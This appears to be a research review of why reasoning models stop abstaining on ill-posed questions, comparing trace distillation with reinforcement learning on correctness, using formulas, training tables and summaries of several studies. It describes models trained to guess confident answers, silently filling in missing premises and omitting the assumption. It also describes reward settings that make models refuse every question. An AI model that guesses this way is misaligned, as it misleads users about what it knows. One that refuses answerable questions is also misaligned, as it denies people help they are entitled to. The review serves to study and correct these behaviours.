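# Lost abstention in reasoning models: distillation from reasoning traces compared with reinforcement learning on correctness

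## Abstention, ill-posed questions and the two training routes

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. Developers of open models mostly make one either by fine-tuning an existing model on traces from a stronger model or by applying reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward for correct final answers. Models trained either way often give a definite answer to a question that has none, where the models they came from would have declined. Researchers have not settled which part of the training causes this.

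GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, includes one that asks how far James runs in a week if he runs 3 sprints, 3 times a week, and each sprint is 60 metres long. The answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. Without the sprint length, the problem has no answer. A model can then respond that the length is missing and request it. This is an abstention, a response that gives no definite answer, either because the question has none as it stands or because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it. The model can also fill in 100 metres and report 900, and a reader who sees only the final answer can't tell that the length was made up.

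### Missing premises and other flaws

A formal definition of this kind of flaw comes from Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. Let P be the set of premises in a problem and Q its question. Write F(P, Q) for the set of answers that follow logically from the premises:

F(P, Q) = {A : P ⊢ A, and A resolves Q}

The symbol ⊢ means "entails". Now take away one premise and call the remaining set P′. The pair (P′, Q) is a missing-premise problem if and only if

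|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1.

This means that the full problem had exactly one valid answer and the shortened one does not. In the James problem, F(P, Q) contains only 540 metres. Without the length of a sprint, the set is empty, because many distances are compatible with the remaining premises but none follows from them. In ordinary logic, the shortened problem can meet the condition only if its set is empty, because removing a premise never adds a new conclusion.

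Ill-posed questions are the wider class of all questions without a single valid answer, including problems whose premises conflict. Contradictory premises entail every candidate answer, so they can't determine which one is correct.

Fan and colleagues built four test sets. Two fit their definition because they start from sound problems and remove one premise. For 582 GSM8K problems, they deleted one numerical condition at random, and people then removed the cases that were still solvable. For 58 competition problems from the MATH dataset, they chose and edited each one by hand. The other two sets stretch the definition. One consists of 50 formulas with unassigned variables, such as the logarithm of a + b. The other has 300 items that join the story of one elementary word problem to the question of a different one, so that a story about cookies ends by asking how many pencils someone has.

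*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) removes more from each GSM8K problem, dropping everything before the final question. Only "how far does he run in a week?" would remain of the James problem. A gap that large is presumably easier to spot than one missing number, so the two versions of GSM8K measure somewhat different skills.

### Declining for other reasons

AbstentionBench covers much more than word problems. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions, grouped into six scenarios: nobody knows the answer, the question rests on a false premise, the answer may have changed since the model was trained, the answer depends on personal opinion, the context lacks a key detail, and the user's intention is unclear.

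Most of these scenarios involve a faulty question. Outdated answers are different, because the question is sound and somebody knows the answer, but the model doesn't. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies only answerable questions. It counts how many a model gets right on SimpleQA and TriviaQA, two sets of factual questions. The study is relevant to guessing, but it includes no ill-posed questions and reports no abstention rate.

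A model can find a missing premise by reading the prompt carefully, because all the evidence of the flaw is there. When the model lacks a fact, the prompt looks normal, and only some internal signal of uncertainty could lead it to abstain. Training could damage one of these abilities and leave the other intact, so the distinction matters when explaining why a model has stopped abstaining.

A model may also decline a request for safety, policy or copyright reasons, when it could answer but its developer does not want it to. Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish these refusals from abstention, and "abstention" excludes them below.

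### Counting abstentions

The abstention rate, which Kirichenko and colleagues call recall, is the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstains. A useless model that replies "I don't know" to everything scores 100%, so precision is also needed. Precision is the share of a model's abstentions that fall on questions calling for them.

Suppose a test contains 100 ill-posed problems and 100 sound ones. A model that declines everything has a precision of 50%. A model that abstains on 50 of the ill-posed problems and 5 of the sound ones has an abstention rate of only 50%, but its precision is 50/55, or about 91%. Precision also depends on the mix of problems, so precision figures from different tests can't be compared directly. If the test had 1,000 sound problems instead of 100 and the second model still declined 5% of them, its precision would drop to 50%.

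Fan and colleagues check for excessive caution in another way. They run the same model on each altered GSM8K or MATH problem and on its original version. A model that has merely become overcautious will also decline to answer the original.

The two groups also define abstention differently. Fan and colleagues require that the response explicitly identify the missing premise and then either decline to answer or ask for the information. Kirichenko and colleagues accept any response that refrains from a direct answer, including one that expresses uncertainty, adds caveats or answers only part of the question. A reply that notes the missing length, assumes 100 metres and reports 900 fails the stricter test but could well pass the looser one. Both studies use another language model as the judge. Fan and colleagues use GPT-4o, while Kirichenko and colleagues use the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct,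 which they found to be 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

### How each route trains a model

Training starts from a checkpoint, a saved set of model weights. The checkpoint may be a base model, trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, or an instruct model, which has also been trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation but has had no special training in long reasoning.

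In trace distillation a stronger model, the teacher, writes all the text. The developer collects questions, usually in mathematics and programming, and has the teacher produce a trace and an answer for each. Many developers then apply a correctness filter, which keeps a trace only if its final answer matches the reference. The student reads the question and the teacher's text up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that the teacher actually wrote. With x for the question, y for the teacher's text and π for the student, the quantity to minimise is

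−Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍before t₎).

The loss weights every token in the trace equally, whether it belongs to an idle remark, a mistake, the correction of that mistake or the final answer. The student generates no text of its own during this training, and the loss has no term for correctness.

Distillation datasets vary widely in size. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes about 800,000 samples that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to make its distilled models. About 600,000 are reasoning traces with correct answers, and the rest cover tasks such as writing and factual questions. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, used 1,000 samples. They first took traces from Google's Gemini, then replaced them a week later with traces from DeepSeek-R1 to make the model s1.1. They also kept wrong answers in the data, and their automatic grader marked 63% of the R1 set correct.

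RL on correctness is on-policy, meaning that the model in training learns from text it has itself just produced. It receives a question and writes a group of separate attempts, 16 in DeepSeek's runs. A program extracts each final answer and compares it with the reference. For mathematics DeepSeek gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else, which includes a reply that abstains. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, then turns each reward into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

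Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable, whether or not the reasoning was sound. When all 16 are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

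*DAPO* (2025), an open RL recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, rewards a match with +1 and penalises a miss with −1. After normalisation, the advantages are the same as under DeepSeek's rule, so the −1 does not discourage guessing any more than that rule does. In addition to the correctness reward, DeepSeek rewards putting the reasoning between designated tags, and *DAPO* penalises responses that run too long.

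Developers often combine the routes. Yao and colleagues distinguish models with distillation only, models with RL only, and models that have a cold start, a round of fine-tuning on reasoning traces, before the RL. DeepSeek-R1 belongs with the last group, although its history is longer than the label suggests:

1. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model on a few thousand cleaned-up traces from an earlier RL-only model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero.
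2. It ran RL with rewards for correct answers and for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting checkpoint write new traces, kept the correct ones, added other material to reach the 800,000 samples, and fine-tuned the base model on that set.
4. It ran RL again. The last 400 of the 1,700 steps included rewards for responses that a separate model rated as helpful and harmless.

The distilled models learned from the same 800,000 samples as R1 did in its third stage, but they skipped its last stage, which may matter for abstention. To train the helpfulness rater used in that stage, DeepSeek had another model choose between pairs of responses. When a prompt was ambiguous, that model was instructed to count a request for clarification as more helpful than an answer based on assumptions. R1 therefore had at least some exposure to a reward that could favour abstaining, and the distilled models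 were not trained with that reward themselves.

### Who writes the text, and what supplies the signal

Going from trace distillation to RL changes two things at once. The student takes over the writing from the teacher, and an answer key takes over from the teacher as the source of the training signal. If a distilled model and an RL model differ in how often they abstain, either change could be responsible. A grid keeps them apart:

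| | Teacher supplies the signal | Answer key supplies the signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher writes the text** | Trace distillation | Trace distillation with a correctness filter, in part |
| **Student writes the text** | On-policy distillation | RL on correctness; fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers |

Filtering traces against the answer key affects only which traces the student sees, but the student still learns by copying them token by token.

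On-policy distillation is useful for separating the two factors. The student writes an answer, and the teacher scores each token by the probability it assigns to that token at that point. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method differs from trace distillation mainly in that the student writes the answer, and from RL mainly in the training signal. The comparison with RL is imperfect, because a score for every token carries far more information than one mark for the whole answer.

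Fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers belongs in the same category as RL, but it is a weaker treatment. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 responses to each training question from a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, and fine-tuned it on up to 8 correct ones per question. The model learned only from its correct responses, whereas RL also makes incorrect ones less likely. The responses were also all generated before training, so they no longer matched what the model would write once its weights changed. The same group also ran RL on this model and distilled stronger models into other copies of it. This is a rare side-by-side comparison, but it measured mathematical accuracy, not abstention.

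### The open models and where they came from

Several models in the abstention literature were trained by both distillation and RL. Agentica and Together AI made the programming model DeepCoder-14B-Preview by running RL on one of DeepSeek's distilled models (Luo, Tan and colleagues, 2025, model card *DeepCoder 14B Preview*). He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, did the same with distilled models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. These models show what RL adds to a distilled model but not what RL does alone.

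QwQ-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is harder to classify by training route. The title of Qwen's report, as cited in the question-answering paper *T$^2$* (2025), includes "Embracing the power of reinforcement learning". That does not establish the starting checkpoint or rule out a cold start, so QwQ-32B is poor evidence about RL-only training. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Tülu 3's developers applied ordinary instruction fine-tuning, then optimisation on human-preference data, then RL on verifiable answers, and released a checkpoint after each stage. Anyone can therefore test the effect of the RL stage by itself.

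| Model | Starting checkpoint | Route |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Cold start and RL, then fine-tuning on 800,000 samples and more RL |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 7B | Trace distillation |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 32B | Qwen2.5-14B, 32B (base) | Trace distillation |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B (base) | Trace distillation |
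| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Trace distillation |
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Trace distillation, 1,000 samples |
| QwQ-32B | Unconfirmed | RL, possibly after a cold start |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B (base) | RL only |
| DeepCoder-14B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | RL after trace distillation |
| Skywork-OR1-7B, 32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill models | RL after trace distillation |
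| Tülu 3 | Llama 3.1 (base) | Instruction and preference training, then RL |

The starting model, listed in the middle column, determines what a comparison can prove. Studies usually compare a reasoning model with the instruct model of the same family. s1.1 and the 70B Llama distillation were trained from that instruct model, so a lower abstention rate means they lost some abstention in training. (Yao and colleagues label the 70B starting point a base model, but DeepSeek lists it as the instruct version.) DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B started from a base model without instruct training. If it abstains less than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the gap may reflect what instruct training added to the latter rather than anything distillation removed.

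DAPO-Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B start from the same checkpoint, so they are the closest match in the table for comparing the two routes. But *DAPO* used 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers, while DeepSeek used 800,000 samples from many fields.

### Three views of the cause

One view blames the correctness reward, which gives credit for a lucky guess but never for an abstention, and holds that distilled students learn to guess from teachers trained with that reward. A second view is that imitating reasoning traces itself weakens abstention, because the student copies text that nearly always ends in a definite answer. A third view is that the training questions matter more than the training route, because a model gets almost no practice in abstaining by either route if nearly every training problem has an answer.

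## The view that correctness rewards are the cause

Those who blame correctness rewards for lost abstention argue that RL on correctness teaches a model to guess, and that distilled students, which never received the reward themselves, learn to guess from their teachers.

### What a guess earns

Suppose a model has a probability p of answering a question correctly. Under a correctness reward, answering earns p on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever p is above zero. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that abstaining is never the best response under binary grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

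A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs c, answering earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−c) = p − c(1 − p)

which is more than 0 only if

p > c/(1 + c).

The threshold is 50% when the penalty c for a wrong answer is 1, 75% when c is 3, and 90% when c is 9. The 2025 paper mistakenly pairs 75% with a penalty of 2. A correctness reward sets c to 0, so the threshold is 0%.

Kalai and colleagues wrote about benchmarks, not RL. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use binary grading, under which a model that guesses will outscore an equally capable one that abstains when unsure. A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds that developers choose data, architectures and algorithms with such scores in mind. RL on correctness has a more direct effect, because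 each update pushes the model towards a higher score.

Training may not produce the behaviour that is best in theory. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested this on GSM8K with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −c for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so it should switch from answering to abstaining at c = 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. With a penalty of about 2.9, the model kept answering. At four times the predicted value, two runs ended with the model answering at most 3% of the problems. The predicted threshold is therefore roughly right but somewhat low, probably because the model got better at the problems during training, which raised the actual threshold. A plain correctness reward has c = 0, which is well below the threshold and so favours answering.

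### Eight attempts at one question

The pressure arises within a single update of the group-relative algorithm. If three of eight attempts at a question are right, four are wrong and one abstains, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29, while the abstention and each wrong answer have an advantage of (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77.

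On this arithmetic alone, abstaining does no worse than a wrong answer, but it does worse than the average answer. The seven attempts that gave an answer have an average advantage of (3 × 1.29 − 4 × 0.77)/7, or about 0.11, against −0.77 for the one that abstained. Training therefore makes whatever the seven have in common, such as ending with a number, slightly more probable, and makes whatever appears only in the abstention, such as a remark that a length is missing, less probable.

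Bottman and Oblomkov derive a general formula for a choice of this kind. Let h be the probability of abstaining on a question and n the number of attempts. If the advantages are not divided by the standard deviation, the expected push towards answering is

(n − 1) × h(1 − h) × (average reward for answering − average reward for abstaining).

With a correctness reward, the last bracket equals p. For a given h, the push against abstaining is therefore strongest on questions the model usually gets right when it tries, where abstaining was a mistake anyway. The push also weakens as h approaches zero, because few groups of attempts then contain an abstention to compare with.

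### When every attempt scores zero

If none of the eight attempts is right, every advantage is zero, so the update does not shift the model towards guessing or abstaining. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) prove a related result for policy-gradient training in general: a model that always gives the same wrong answer receives no gradient.

Ill-posed questions are the extreme case because they have no valid answer, so developers normally leave them out of the training set. If one were included, no response could earn the reward except by matching a faulty answer key, so a correctness reward favors neither guessing nor abstaining on these questions. The proof by Kalai and colleagues does not apply here either, because it assumes that at least one response would score 1.

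Any loss of abstention on ill-posed questions must therefore generalise from training on questions that do have answers. Bottman and Oblomkov found this kind of spillover in a different task. Their models judged whether a Python function was correct or buggy, and had to support a verdict of "buggy" with an input on which the function failed. In one run, they trained a model only on buggy programs. Before training, it called 80% of correct programs correct. After 30 steps, it called none of them correct. The reward had made the model more inclined to call any program buggy, including correct ones.

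A readiness to answer could spread in the same way from sound problems to ill-posed ones. The parallel is loose, however, because the code model gave its verdict at the start of its response, while a reasoning model answers or abstains after a long trace in which it may well find the flaw. Bottman and Oblomkov's abstention runs also contained no ill-posed problems, so they did not measure this spillover directly.

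### Reinforcement learning on answerable problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, ran the experiment needed to test this view. They used RL to train four models on mathematics problems with known answers, then tested them on questions without any. The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems. Two of the models were base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and two were instruction-tuned, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. None was a distilled reasoning model, so the results concern RL alone.

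Training ran for 200 steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO compares each reward with a prediction from a second network instead of a group average, but an abstention still receives 0, the same as an error. The penalty for drifting away from the starting model was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001.

Three test sets measured abstention:

- UMWP contains unanswerable maths word problems labelled by people, of which the group used 600.
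- SelfAware has 1,032 factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located.
- The SUM test set (for Synthetic Unanswerable Math) has 246 altered competition problems that people had checked.

Shi and colleagues built SUM by asking OpenAI's o3-mini to make DeepScaleR problems unanswerable. o3-mini could delete a key condition, make it vague, make it unrealistic, ask about something not in the problem, or remove the question. It could also decline if no plausible change was available. In one original problem, someone writes the whole numbers from 1 up to some limit on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, so the erased number is 7. The altered problem omits the condition that the list starts at 1, so other answers also fit. If the list runs from 27 to 44, for example, the erased number is 37. A model trained with standard RL assumed that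 there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Abstention fell for all four models on all three sets. On UMWP, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 30% to 8%. After training, no model abstained on more than 8% of UMWP or 2% of the SUM test. The highest rate after training was 16%, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on SelfAware.

This is good evidence that RL on correctness can reduce abstention on questions outside the training data. Like the Tülu 3 comparison, the study tests the same model before and after RL, so it avoids the uncertainty about starting points that affects most of the distilled models. Several features of its design still limit the conclusions it can support.

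All the models had low abstention rates before training, between 0 and 20% when averaged over the test sets. The paper's abstract reports reductions of more than 80%, but when the starting rate is low, a relative reduction of that size can be a drop of a few percentage points. These runs don't show whether a model that abstained on most ill-posed questions before training would keep a larger share of its abstentions or lose more in absolute terms.

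The test also counted only one form of abstention. The prompt told the model to put "I don't know" in the answer box if it did not know, and the grader looked for exactly those words. A response explaining that the length of a sprint is missing would count as a failure if it left out the phrase. RL strongly affects how a model formats its final answer, so part of the measured change could be a change in wording. The test could also understate the loss. If the instruct model pointed out the flaw in ordinary prose before training, the measured starting rate would be too low and the true loss would be larger than reported.

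Shi and colleagues also did not distil any of the four models. Their experiment shows that RL reduced abstention, but not whether fine-tuning the same checkpoints on a teacher's traces would have reduced it by less, the same amount or more.

### Adding unanswerable problems to the training

In a second set of runs, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems, for which "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0. The reward for the other problems did not change. The table gives abstention rates on the three unanswerable sets, and accuracy on GSM8K and on 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). The first figure in each cell is for standard RL and the second is for the 10% mix.

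| Model | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM test | GSM8K accuracy | AMC accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

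The effect is very large for the three larger models and far exceeds the abstention that standard RL had removed. Accuracy mostly fell by 0 to 5 percentage points. Three of the models lost 7 to 10 points on the AMC problems, but that is only three or four problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the Qwen models lost nothing and Llama lost 3 points.

The group also tried mixes of 1%, 30% and 50%. A 1% mix made little difference. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on about 80% of the unanswerable questions with a 10% mix and about 95% with 30% or more. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B changed little with 10% but reached about 90% with 30%, possibly because it seldom wrote "I don't know" to begin with, and RL can only reinforce responses that the model produces. With a 50% mix, average accuracy on the answerable sets fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct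 stayed at 50% or above.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about their own uncertainty, because the models improved on SelfAware, which doesn't test mathematics. But all the SelfAware questions they used are unanswerable, so a model that had become quick to say "I don't know" to any factual question would score just as well. They did not report abstentions on comparable factual questions that have answers. Some of the training labels were also wrong. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample of o3-mini's altered problems and judged 87% to be properly unanswerable, so the reward for "I don't know" may have been undeserved on the rest.

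The mixing result does not prove that the training questions, rather than the reward, were at fault, because the experiment changed both. It added unanswerable problems and a reward for abstaining that applied only to those problems. Without that reward, the added problems would have been useless, since every response to them would have scored 0. Separating the two effects requires keeping the questions fixed and changing the reward.

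### Changing only the reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with factual questions. They used the group-relative algorithm to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a question-answering benchmark, under two reward rules. The binary rule gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. The three-level rule gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error.

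The three-level rule gives the eight attempts above a mean reward of −0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.927. The right answers have an advantage of 1.21, the wrong ones −0.94 and the abstention 0.13, so the update now makes abstaining more probable on this question. With five right answers and two wrong ones, the mean would be positive and the abstention's advantage negative. The abstention's advantage is positive only when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group, which matches the 50% threshold for c = 1.

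These are the results on CRAG when the models had no retrieved documents. The abstention rate is 100% minus the rates of correct and wrong answers.

| Model and training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Llama, binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama, three-level reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen, before training | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% |
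| Qwen, binary reward | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen, three-level reward | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention. Most of the lost abstentions became wrong answers. For Llama, correct answers rose by 2.7 points and wrong answers by 12.7. The three-level reward had the opposite effect with the same questions, algorithm and starting models.

A further set of runs varied a, the reward for abstaining. An answer with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering earns more than abstaining when p is above (1 + a)/2. The results are for Llama on CRAG with retrieved documents, where the model abstained on 7.7% of questions before training.

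| Reward for abstaining (a) | Threshold for answering | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (binary) | 0% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The abstention rate rises with each increase in the threshold. Even at −0.5, where abstaining is penalized, the rate is twice as high after training as before. Abstention disappears only when it earns the same reward as an error. This is the best evidence that the reward itself controls how often a model abstains.

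*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replicated this result by training the same two models with a 1/0 reward on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Abstention on that dataset fell from 32.5% to 0 for Qwen and from 6.0% to 0 for Llama. It also fell on datasets that were not used in training. Qwen's rate went from 17.0% to 0 on TriviaQA, from 21.8% to 0 on the biomedical set BioASQ, and from 5.8% to 0.1% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks.

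Some of the lost abstention was excessive caution. On Natural Questions, Qwen's abstention rate fell by 32.5 points, while its correct answers rose by 14 points and its errors by 18.5. Abstaining less on ill-posed questions cannot add correct answers, because any definite answer to them is unjustified.

Gao and colleagues also found that the loss can be hard to reverse. They trained Llama with the 1/0 reward and then switched to a reward that favours abstaining whenever none of the sampled answers is correct. The abstention rate stayed at 0% because the model no longer produced abstentions for the new reward to reinforce. When they used the new reward for a quarter of the first-stage data, the final abstention rate was 47%.

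Rewards can also make a model abstain too often. With a small batch size, the three-level reward led Gao and colleagues' model to abstain on every question. Wei and colleagues saw nearly the same outcome when they replaced their language model grader with a simple matching rule. Such a rule presumably rejects many correct answers because of their wording, which reduces the average reward for answering.

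These all test missing knowledge rather than missing premises. A few experiments come closer to mathematics. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applies a three-level reward to medical questions and competition problems, and reports that a moderate reward for abstaining cuts errors without a severe loss of accuracy. *Abstain-R1* (2026) adds a reward for correctly clarifying an unanswerable query. The experiment by Shi and colleagues remains the main support here for the specific claim that a correctness reward reduces abstention on ill-posed problems, but its starting abstention rates were low and it used strict phrase matching.

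### Passing the habit to a student

The claim about distilled models has weaker support. A student would plausibly copy a teacher that guesses, and Fan and colleagues suggest that the habit spreads this way. The correctness filter could add to the effect. If a teacher abstained on a training question, its response would not match the reference answer, and the filter would discard the trace. The answer key would then influence the student's behaviour even though the student received no reward for correctness.

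Li and Ng compared six pairs of models on three tests of factual accuracy and found more hallucination in the reasoning model of each pair. They attribute this to rewards based only on the final answer. But in four of the six pairs, the reasoning model is one of DeepSeek's distilled students, which had no RL of its own. The increase in these pairs could equally well come from behavior learned from R1 or from damage done by the fine-tuning. The students' different starting points also confound the comparison, and hallucination rates do not measure how often a model abstained.

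A more serious difficulty is that models in the reward experiments also stopped abstaining in some control runs without a reward. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen on the reference answers to the CRAG questions, with no teacher. Both models stopped abstaining altogether, and Llama's accuracy without retrieval fell from 40.1% to 28.9%. Gao and colleagues did the same with Natural Questions and also recorded an abstention rate of 0 for both models. Fine-tuning did not have this effect when the training text included abstentions. Wei and colleagues also trained each model on its own reasoning traces, choosing traces that ended in "I don't know" for questions the model never answered correctly. Llama then abstained on 11.5% of CRAG questions and Qwen on 23.4%, close to their original rates.

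A correctness reward is therefore enough to remove abstention, but supervised training on only definite answers can remove it too. Those answers were short facts, not long reasoning traces from a stronger model, so the result does not show how much trace distillation would reduce abstention.

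## The view that imitating reasoning traces is a cause in its own right

The second view extends the fine-tuning results of Wei et al. and Gao et al. from short answers to reasoning traces. On this view, a model trained to imitate text in which every question gets a definite answer would stop abstaining, even if the teacher's training had never included a correctness reward.

### What the loss does to abstention

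The distillation loss is small when the student finds every token of the teacher's text probable. Take the point where the working ends and the reply begins, and simplify it to a choice between a definite answer and an abstention. If a fraction f of the training examples abstain at this point, and the student gives abstaining a probability q, the average loss there is

L(q) = −(1 − f) log(1 − q) − f log q

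The loss is lowest when q = f, which means the student's abstention rate matches the rate in the training text. When every example ends in a definite answer, f is 0, the second term disappears, and the loss keeps falling until q reaches 0.

The same formula gives the size of each push. A model computes q = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) from a raw score z, and the derivative of the loss with respect to z is q − f. When f is 0, a student that would abstain 30% of the time gets a push of 0.3 towards answering, and one that would abstain 3% of the time gets a push of 0.03.

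The imitation loss pushes the student to answer just as strongly on problems it always fails as on easy ones, because the training text contains the teacher's answer whether or not the student could have found it. In RL on correctness, the push to answer depends on the model's own chance of being right.

If no training question is ill-posed, two students can have the same training loss even if one abstains on every ill-posed question and the other never does. The argument that imitation causes lost abstention, like the argument about rewards, therefore depends on whether the training teaches something that carries over to ill-posed questions.

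### What the working teaches

A short reference answer gives the model only a few tokens to imitate. The mathematics samples in DeepSeek's distillation set average about 6,100 tokens, so the model is trained almost entirely on the teacher's reasoning, including what the teacher does when something looks wrong or incomplete.

*DeepSeek-R1* prints a few of these samples in full. One answers a programming exercise to write a dictionary class with methods for adding a word and looking it up. The exercise doesn't specify whether upper and lower case matter. Partway through, R1's reasoning includes a guess that "Apple" and "apple" are different entries, and then continues. It next includes a remark that the exercise doesn't specify how to handle empty strings, and again continues. The final reply presents the code and an explanation of each method but mentions neither point.

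The mathematics sample is about finding the only whole number n that meets a certain condition. R1 finds n = 12, considers whether there could be others, and settles the matter by noting that the question says there is only one. (Its algebra had in fact already ruled out the alternatives.)

Both moves are sensible where they occur, because a programming exercise usually has an obvious default and competition problems are nearly always sound. But a student model that copies such traces gets practice in noticing a gap, filling it with an assumption and leaving the assumption out of the answer. Applied to the James problem without its sprint length, the same steps produce a confident answer of 900 metres. Two samples can't show how common the pattern is among 800,000, so this mechanism is plausible but unmeasured.

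### What the correctness filter removes

The filter strengthens the argument because it can make the training text more definite than the teacher is. Suppose a teacher abstains on 10% of 1,000 prompts and gives definite answers to the other 900, of which 720 are right. The filter discards the 180 wrong answers and the 100 abstentions because they don't match the reference. The student trains on the remaining 720 traces, which all end in a definite answer, so f in the notation above has gone from 10% to 0. A teacher that abstained on half the prompts would also produce a set without abstentions, though a smaller one, so even a cautious teacher can produce a student that never declines.

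Taking several attempts at each prompt strengthens the selection against abstention. If the teacher abstains in 90% of attempts at a hard problem, answers wrongly in 5% and answers correctly in 5%, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. The problem is therefore more likely than not to enter the training set with a confident solution, even though the teacher usually abstains on it.

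The effect is worst if a flawed problem accidentally ends up in the prompts with its old answer key. If the James problem is missing its sprint length but the answer in the key is still 540 metres, the filter keeps only traces that happen to assume 60 metres and discards any that abstain.

DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt, then filtered them. When fixed rules could not grade a response, DeepSeek-V3 compared it with the reference answer. DeepSeek also removed traces that were hard to read because they mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. It is unknown how often the unfiltered responses abstained, so the filter may have removed many abstentions or hardly any.

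The s1 datasets are a useful contrast because Muennighoff and colleagues deliberately kept wrong traces, wanting the student to learn the process of reasoning. Their grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, graded 464 of the 1,000 Gemini traces and 370 of the 1,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces as wrong. The error rate is high partly because the team chose mostly questions that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the student's starting checkpoint, had failed to answer.

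An abstention would have counted as incorrect, so some of the 370 could be abstentions. Probably few are, since there is little reason to abstain on competition problems with known answers. The group had also removed some faulty questions earlier, when it screened out items with formatting problems such as references to nonexistent images.

In the AbstentionBench results below, s1.1 kept no more abstention than DeepSeek's distilled models. It should have kept more if the correctness filter were the main cause of the loss. On the imitation view, training on text with few or no abstentions is enough to cause the loss, and a teacher answering ordinary competition problems will produce such text without any filtering.

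### The 200,000 other examples

DeepSeek's distilled models also trained on about 200,000 samples unrelated to reasoning, and these might have preserved some abstention. DeepSeek lists the full set by domain. The last column of this table is the number of samples multiplied by their average length.

| Domain | Samples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56% |
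| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36% |
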